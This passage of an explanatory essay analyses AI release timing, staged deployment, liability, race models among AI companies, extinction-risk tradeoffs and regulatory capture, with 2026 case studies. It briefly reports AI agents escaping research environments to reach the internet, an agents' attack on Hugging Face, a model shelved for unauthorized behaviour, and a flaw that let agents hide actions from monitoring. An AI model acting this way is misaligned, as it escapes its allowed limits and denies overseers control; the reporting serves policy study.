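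Suppose, again with invented figures, that using AI everywhere is worth $100 million in each of two periods, but there is a 26% chance that it is harmful and also does $400 million of damage in each period. One period of full use then loses $4 million on average. If people can stop using AI, full use from the start is still the best choice, because they learn in the first period whether it is harmful. There is a 74% chance that they can go on to gain $100 million in the second period, which is worth $74 million on average, so the average gain over both periods is $70 million.

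If nobody can stop, full use loses $4 million in both periods. The best choice is to start with slightly less than half of the users and expand if no harm appears, which gains about $14 million on average. For the same chance and size of harm, whether full or partial use is better therefore depends on whether users can stop.

One reason to release AI early is that people learn about its harms by using it. If lab tests can reveal the same harms, early use teaches people nothing extra, and if those harms can't be reversed, people should be more cautious.

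The right assumption depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But a developer can test in a laboratory whether an AI model helps with a pathogen. Gans's case for speed is also weaker for weapons. He assumes that stopping AI use prevents all further damage, but withdrawing an AI model does not stop an epidemic that it has helped to start.

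In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. He prefers this to a pause or to releasing every product to everyone.

### When staged release is better

To see when such an experiment is worthwhile, suppose the company gives a tenth of its users access to the model with the 2% chance of a flaw during the two months of testing. Society gets a tenth of the benefit early, but those users also suffer a tenth of any damage that a full release would cause before the company could fix the flaw.

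| Choice | Average damage prevented | Benefit lost by waiting | Net gain for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Test for two months with no users (finds 70% of flaws) | $280 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| Staged release that finds 70% of flaws | $252 million | $180 million | $72 million |
| Staged release that finds 90% of flaws | $324 million | $180 million | $144 million |

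Staged release is slightly worse than waiting with no users if the early users reveal nothing new. It becomes better once early users raise the chance of finding the flaw above about 72%, which seems easy to reach for flaws that show up in ordinary use, such as Bing's trouble with long conversations.

This assumes that damage rises in proportion to the number of users. If a single early user could do all $20 billion of the damage, staged release might prevent none of it and would still cost $180 million. A developer can reduce this danger by choosing early users carefully, but those users may not behave like the public.

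Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which harm also rises with the number of users. Society should release a product to everyone if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and to a limited group first if the expected harm is larger but new evidence could still favor a full release. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example.

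For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and his co-authors drop the limited stage, and the regulator either allows or forbids the product. That seems too strict, because a release can be permanent for the first users and still help a regulator decide whether to allow more users, as in Gans's model.

When a regulator does not know whether a company will learn more as time passes or as people use its technology, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) recommends a cap on how fast the technology may expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the company learns. For instance, a regulator might let a company double its users each month and tighten the limit after a serious incident. A regulator that knew more about how the company learns might do better on average with another rule.

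Limiting the number of users does not undo what researchers have already learned. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research and development as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

### Can liability make a company wait?

Making the company pay for all the damage may not align its interests with society's if it underestimates the risk or can't pay in full. In the first example, a company liable for all the damage would wait, because it would expect testing to save it $280 million, more than the $60 million cost of the delay. But if it believed that the chance of a flaw was 0.4% instead of 2%, it would expect to save only $56 million and would release the model. A company that knew the true chance but could pay at most $4 billion would also expect to save only $56 million.

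In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, optimistic developers underestimate what they will have to pay, and limited liability protects them from the largest claims. An upfront tax based on expected harm could correct for their optimism if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But optimists would owe more, so they would pretend to be more worried than they are.

The 2026 version of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's paper proposes that the regulator control the number of users directly. The regulator allows either a full release or a limited one, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Making approval depend on the results of the limited release achieves the best outcome. The first version (2023) had found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that testing combined with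 liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

That outcome is best under the regulator's beliefs, which the model uses to measure welfare. If the optimistic developer is right about the risk, the same rule will keep useful products off the market. Guerreiro and his co-authors accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce damage claims. The developer in their model charges customers the full value of the product, so it leaves out how a company can be too cautious when it pays for all the damage but gets only part of the benefit.

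### When the possible loss is human extinction

Extinction is harder to put into a calculation than a loss of $20 billion. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the value people place on their own lives. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of annual consumption.

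If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is ten and society should use AI, but if the risk is 2%, the ratio is five and society should stop at once. Nobody knows the true risk, and Jones made up both figures to show how much the decision depends on it.

The answer also depends on how much people value becoming richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, a society facing the 1% risk should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extra income loses its value faster, as economists often assume, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

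Society should accept much more risk if AI brings medical progress. In a second version of the model, society faces the risk only once, and under the more cautious assumption it should accept a risk of at most 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%. Infinite income alone would raise it only to about 7%, because rich people gain little from more money but still gain a lot from longer lives.

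Jones asks whether to accept a fixed risk, not whether to wait while safety improves, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that pauses were worthwhile in some cases under the corrected model.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that superintelligence would prevent those deaths. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by about one percentage point. If ordinary medicine lowered the death rate, fewer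 people would die during the wait, and a longer delay could be worthwhile.

Bostrom finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases, though, his best plan is for developers to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). On these assumptions, a delay for testing once the system exists is easier to justify than a long pause before anyone builds it.

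In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote in a comment on the paper that he would not argue that counting only living people is correct. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If their lives count too, a year's delay gives up only a tiny part of what is at stake, so even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify it.

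## Does competition punish a company that waits?

A company that delays a release has to consider how its rivals will respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can get ahead by skimping on safety.

### How a race lowers safety

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

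If a team builds a working AI, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can still win, but only if its safety level is more than D below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower's AI will then work with a probability of just under s − D, which is also what winning is worth to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It will therefore cut its safety and overtake if:

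s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader can afford a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This agrees with the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. The follower could win by setting its own safety level just below 0.2, but a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. The more capable team wins, as it would if both were equally careful, but with a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

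0.4 is only the best case for this lead. If the follower dropped all its precautions, by mistake or out of recklessness, the leader would have to cut its own to 0.2 to stay ahead.

The paper's model has no legal minimum for safety, but one is easy to add. Suppose the law forbids any safety level below 0.5. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 without the follower catching up, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 30%. The law also raises the leader's average payoff from 0.4 to 0.7 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.35. In general, with a legal minimum of f, the leader can reach a safety level of f + D if that is more than D/e.

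The law helps mainly by restricting the follower. A minimum safety level of 0.3 would let the leader move up to 0.5, even though the leader already exceeds 0.3. A careful leader therefore has a reason to want a law that requires less safety than it already provides. But a minimum below 0.2 would change nothing, because the follower doesn't want to go that low. This assumes that a regulator can measure safety, which is much harder for a real AI model than in an equation.

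### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody has fixed the teams' capabilities in advance. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average gap between two teams is 0.2, as in the example. With e still at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 40% | 76% |
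| Only their own capability | 73% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 60% | 80% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this happens because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. With five teams, the average gap between them is only 0.1. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

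More surprisingly, information about capability increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether it needs to. In the table, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be more careful. Public knowledge can become the more dangerous of the two when teams mind losing more and capability is more important.

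Today's companies are closest to the last row, since anyone can compare the systems they release. However, the race in the model happens once and has one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can change their speed in response to a rival's.

### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop developing AI at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady rate, but more slowly than the companies can develop AI. Once the more capable company gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

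If the danger is low, two competing companies race. If it is high, each company benefits from slowing down when the other does, even if it cares only about profit. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects the other to do. When they slow down, the leader stops at a certain point and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. It loses its lead, but the rival has no reason to rush past because it would risk the same disaster.

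This is more encouraging than the one-off race, but it requires each company to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down is harder to sustain if a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Frontier developers can do this by deploying models internally. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the danger is high, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

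*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that one careful company acting alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Its model follows three companies from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they use for capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to about 54%.

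The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by Lifland's group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. Its comparison between one company holding back and a rule for all companies is more useful, though the size of the difference depends on the same assumptions.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after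 that had a 20% chance of being the last.

The participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last two analyses in advance, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. Participants also risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. The experiment is weak evidence about how chief executives behave, but it suggests that seeing a rival act carelessly can make people careless too.

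### Can competitors agree to be careful?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that a race can lower safety, but they think companies can often avoid this. Their first argument is that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and it knows more about the market and the rules. If a company gains less by being first, it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

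They also point out that AI development may be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. In such a contest, companies can reward each other's care and punish carelessness, but they still have a reason to hurry, especially when the leaders are close together.

Whether a company takes care depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same, and on what it would gain or lose in each case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gets 10 if both take care, 8 if it alone cuts corners, 4 if both cut corners, and 0 if it alone takes care. It should take care if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

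If loyal customers or a government contract raised the lone careful company's payoff from 0 to 2, care would be worthwhile if the other company had a more than one-half chance of being careful too. But if the payoff for cutting corners alone were 12 instead of 8, and the lone careful company still got 0, care would not be worthwhile in a single round, however sure a company was that the other would be careful.

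Askell and colleagues want to change companies' incentives as well as build trust. They propose joint safety research, more outside oversight, and rewards for companies that follow good standards. Companies could then agree on safety and still compete on everything else.

They cite the American nuclear industry, which has an organization that inspects plants and shares good practice. It has generally done better than a similar programme in the chemicals industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. So even their example of cooperation between competitors seems to need legal enforcement. Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't keep lowering safety standards to beat each other, probably because regulation and lawsuits make unsafe drugs expensive for them.

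### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition can also make companies safer, through what it calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good safety practice pushes others to match it. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

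In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, safety precautions only slow a team down. If the recruits and customers they attracted made up for half of that delay, the leader in the example, with its lead of 0.2, could maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Amodei's argument therefore makes sense in theory, but his evidence for how much of the delay companies really make up is mostly his own experience of hiring.

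There are a few signs that rivals do copy Anthropic. OpenAI followed it in promising to admit embedded evaluators. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, OpenAI also planned to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Both measures are easier for a company to accept than a long delay, so they show that good practice can spread when it requires little sacrifice.

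Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence on other companies' safety practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice. If the best practice is still far from good enough, as thezvi believes, the improvement in safety does not justify the added speed. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts would work to some extent. This seems the strongest point against using the race to the top to justify staying at the frontier.

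### What happened to companies that waited

In 2022, Google and Anthropic both had chatbots that they had not released to the public, and OpenAI got ahead of them by releasing ChatGPT. Within four months, both companies had begun releasing chatbots of their own. The closest thing to a measured penalty for waiting is the fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value in the week it announced Bard, but it counts as one only if investors feared that Google was behind.

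Anthropic's delay does not seem to have done it lasting damage. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, although the company was still unprofitable. Most of the money came from companies that used its models in their own products. Anthropic may have lost its chance at ChatGPT's mass audience, but there was still room for it to sell to businesses. Nobody can tell what it would have earned if it had released Claude before ChatGPT came out.

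Later cases are easier to date, but the companies have published few figures for what they lost.

| Decision | Length | Reason given | Reported effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones a model with published weights (July 2025) | Open-ended, after an earlier delay of a month | More safety tests | No figure |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (2026) | About four months | Safeguards against misuse for hacking were not ready | A "significant chunk" of its lead, by Amodei's estimate |
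| OpenAI pauses training (August 2026) | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | No figure |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation (September 2026) | 11 days | A model gained internet access | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Open-ended | Unauthorized behaviour | No figure |
| Anthropic delays its next training run (November 2026) | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement |
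| Anthropic delays the use of new models in AI research (November 2026) | 14 days for each model | To slow AI's improvement of itself | No figure |

Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI needed more time to test its open model because it could not recall the weights once they were published. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, another model with public weights, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of an American report. Developers who wanted a free model could therefore use a rival's immediately. But OpenAI earned its money from other products, so delaying this one put little revenue at risk.

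Anthropic finished training a Mythos-level model by February 2026 and released it to the public in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Amodei. Before the release, Anthropic gave access only to about 50 selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defences against hackers. thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser. He also wrote that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer at first kept from the public entirely.

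Amodei disclosed the length of the delay in October, in reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, who had accused Anthropic of wanting to build superintelligence first. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei also said Anthropic had turned away companies controlled from China. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

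Outsiders disagreed about how large that lead was. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi cites an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos put Anthropic only narrowly ahead of OpenAI, and notes that another commentator doubted the comparison. OpenAI was already preparing Spud, a large new model. If Naam is right, Anthropic could have lost its whole lead in four months.

Big Technology asked whether the claimed danger was partly marketing, or an excuse for not having enough computing power to serve the public. Those motives may have played a part, but the partners included large security companies that could test Anthropic's claims themselves. thezvi thought a false claim would have quickly backfired. A restricted release also doesn't remove all the danger. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

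In August OpenAI stopped some training of its most powerful models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It kept training and testing on a smaller scale to check how models behaved and whether its new safeguards worked, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and in OpenAI's own settings, and some agents moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause delayed training by 11 days, but it also let the company find flaws that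 a later model might have used.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. It had probably planned the launch long before, not in reaction to OpenAI's trouble, but customers choosing a model that week had a new one from Anthropic. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra sales that an improved model would have brought, which nobody outside the company can measure.

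On 30 November Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay to the next training run. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These staff would otherwise have been building a more capable model, so the delay had a drawback even if it did not appear in the accounts.

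If the leading American AI companies are about three months apart, six weeks is almost half of a typical lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. In *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Global News interpreted the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace. That seems right, and the race model would predict it for a company whose rivals don't have to wait.

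Investors did not punish Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares had fallen below their first sale price of $83 the week before, but they closed at $106.45 that day, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. Anthropic's share-sale documents had also disclosed a delay in October, so some investors already knew about it.

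A model that starts training in January would not have reached customers before the end of 2026 even without the delay, so any loss of customers will come after that. In the meantime, Anthropic can sell the models it released in November.

These cases count against the claim that any company that pauses for a few weeks will be overtaken for good. They don't show that waiting is harmless, because companies choose when to wait, and they are more likely to do so when they have a lead or other products to sell. All the delays with a known length lasted four months or less. A company that was behind, or that waited for a year, might do much worse.

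### Can rivals tell whether a company is waiting?

Some of these delays are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, and Anthropic's partners knew they had Mythos before the public did. Outsiders can't check the dates of Anthropic's training run, and the 14-day wait is even harder to check because it exempts research on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

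So far, outside evaluators have only partly solved this problem. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing AI development inside Anthropic, but before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. At OpenAI, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

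On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It asked for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It also published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hoping the industry would adopt a common metric.

Armstrong and his colleagues might worry about this, because in their model teams can become less careful when they know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh would probably welcome it, because in their model companies can respond to what they see before it is too late. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for AI companies, which compete over many models. But a perplexity score shows only how capable a model is, so a rival would still need someone inside OpenAI to tell it whether the company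 has paused.

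## Why would an AI company ask to be regulated?

OpenAI says it wants shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. A company could also have other reasons to ask for rules, some of which have little to do with safety. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can compare its behaviour with what they would expect from each motive.

| Possible motive | What the company should do if this is right | What would count against it |
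|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Ask for the same rules whether it is ahead or behind, and give up money for safety | Warnings that appear only when they help the business |
| A level field | Ask for rules that bind its closest rivals as well as itself | Support for rules its closest rivals could escape |
| A burden on smaller rivals | Prefer high fixed costs without exemptions | Support for exempting small companies |
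| Forestalling harsher rules | Offer mild rules when strict ones look likely, and try to block stricter ones | Requests for strict rules when none are coming |
| Protection from liability | Ask that companies which obey the rules be safe from lawsuits | A request to stay liable |
| Reputation | Choose cheap measures that people will notice | Large sacrifices made in private |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and its founders, lawyers and investors may not share the same ones.

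### Is the concern sincere?

Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016. He asked the Senate to make tests compulsory in July 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, points out that he made the same arguments while Anthropic was catching up and still makes them now that it leads. This is good evidence that he did not invent the danger to protect a lead. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company that is behind also gains if the law slows the leader.

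Anthropic has also lost business over a principle. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute was not about safety regulation, and the refusal may have pleased employees and some customers. But a company that cared only about revenue would probably have allowed those uses.

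David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The challenge is fair, since Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

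Amodei answers that other companies would build the technology anyway, and that a careful developer lowers the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it. Someone who sincerely feared AI could then work there, even though 18% is still horrible. But if Anthropic speeds up the race and raises the risk to 22%, they should leave. Nobody can measure whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk, so Amodei can be sincere and still be wrong to stay.

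*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) draws on its author's long experience of judging corporate claims to conclude that Anthropic's leaders "aren’t faking it" about their safety concerns. It also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that the staff were genuinely worried but thought the company profited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve. Shapira argued that if Anthropic can build AI responsibly, everyone else feels entitled to build it too.

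### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the companies they regulate. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carrier. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more precisely, as policy that harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. Under this definition, a law that a company requested is not capture if it doesn't harm the public interest, however much the company gains from it.

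In 2023 Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen accused the large AI companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Other investors agreed, including Elad Gil, who wrote that regulation would favour the big incumbents and drive AI development overseas, although he considered AI an existential risk in the long run. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, replied that venture capitalists had a financial interest in unregulated AI. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen and LeCun among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seemed to serve their own interests.

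Andreessen later said that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and had told him not to fund AI start-ups, according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is one man's account of private meetings, and he paraphrased part of it. If it is accurate, it shows that some officials wanted a concentrated industry, but not that the companies had asked for one.

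Sacks made the same charge in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of stirring up state regulation that hurt start-ups. Critics noted that his venture fund had backed an AI start-up serving government contractors, according to the Croatian tportal report *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Sacks says he and the fund have sold most of their AI holdings. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make Sacks's charge or Amodei's warnings about AI's dangers false.

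In September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Sacks wrote a post telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He argued that they didn't need anyone's permission, because they had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a growing lead. He said that demanding their preferred regulations first would prove they were after regulatory capture.

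This argument is in tension with itself. If the two companies have no close rivals, they can slow down safely, but they also have little need for rules that keep rivals out. They have a motive for regulatory capture if rivals are close behind, but then they also have an honest reason to want a law before they slow down. Townhall itself puts Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. Sacks's advice works best for a short delay, which a leader can make without losing its lead. Both companies have since made some short delays.

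Sacks also denied that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". This criticism is more useful, because a company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a friendly one, even if the evaluator is honest. Under Amodei's later proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests. That would partly answer the objection if the government decided who got a licence.

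A public regulator can also be captured by AI's opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups might influence a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition.

After Amodei's second essay, Sacks repeated the charge, writing that the proposed rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*). If this is a strategy, it has not worked so far. Congress has passed none of what Amodei wants, and his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

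### How much would rules hurt a smaller company?

Sacks is right about how fixed costs work. Suppose a law requires audits and reports that cost every company $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
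| $50 million | 20% | None |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays a share of its revenue 1,000 times larger than the biggest company does. With a $500 million threshold, it pays nothing, so the objection no longer applies to most start-ups. The licensing threshold Altman proposed in 2023 would also have spared most small companies, and a company that wanted to put start-ups out of business would have no reason to offer such an exemption.

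The threshold creates a smaller problem for companies that grow. A company that reaches $500 million suddenly owes $10 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to cover the new cost. It might prefer to stay below the threshold for a while or sell itself to a larger company. Phasing in the requirements would reduce this effect.

For a company that wants to compete at the frontier, $10 million is a minor expense, equal to 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. One of the economists Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn’t apply when we’re talking about billion-dollar training runs". The high cost of computing power already keeps most start-ups out.

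Some of the rules that Amodei wants would also cost the largest companies the most. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue makes about $137 million in sales a day. Losing even one day's sales to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cost it almost 14 times as much as the audits. The charge of regulatory capture therefore fits audits and paperwork better than it fits rules that slow releases.

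A revenue threshold also leaves some questions open, because revenue measures a company's size, not how dangerous its model is. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would be exempt, even if it trained the world's most capable model. A bank with $50 billion in revenue would be subject to the rules if it adapted a small model to sort its mail. If auditing each model cost $10 million and the bank had 100 models, it would owe $1 billion. This is Sacks's objection about custom models, and an exemption for small companies does not answer it.

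Lawmakers can add a second threshold, based on computing power or capability. If the law applies only to companies above both thresholds, the bank's small models are exempt, but so is the laboratory with no revenue. If it applies to companies above either one, it covers the laboratory but also the bank. For dangerous capabilities, it seems better to ignore revenue and consider only the model, perhaps with public money to help small developers pay for tests.

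Meta's revenue is so large that $10 million hardly matters to it, but a regulator might refuse to approve an open model because Meta can't recall it after release. Townhall calls Meta the competitor most exposed to an approval system, because Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend its open models. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a commercial motive to support strict rules on published weights. But the danger from published weights is also real, and a rule can both help a company's sales and protect the public.

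A small developer below the threshold could also publish a capable model, or remove the refusals from another developer's model. Safety advocates worry about this, as VandeHei and Allen point out in response to Sacks. A threshold that protects start-ups from paperwork also exempts these modified models, unless the law has a separate rule for them.

### What has research on capture found?

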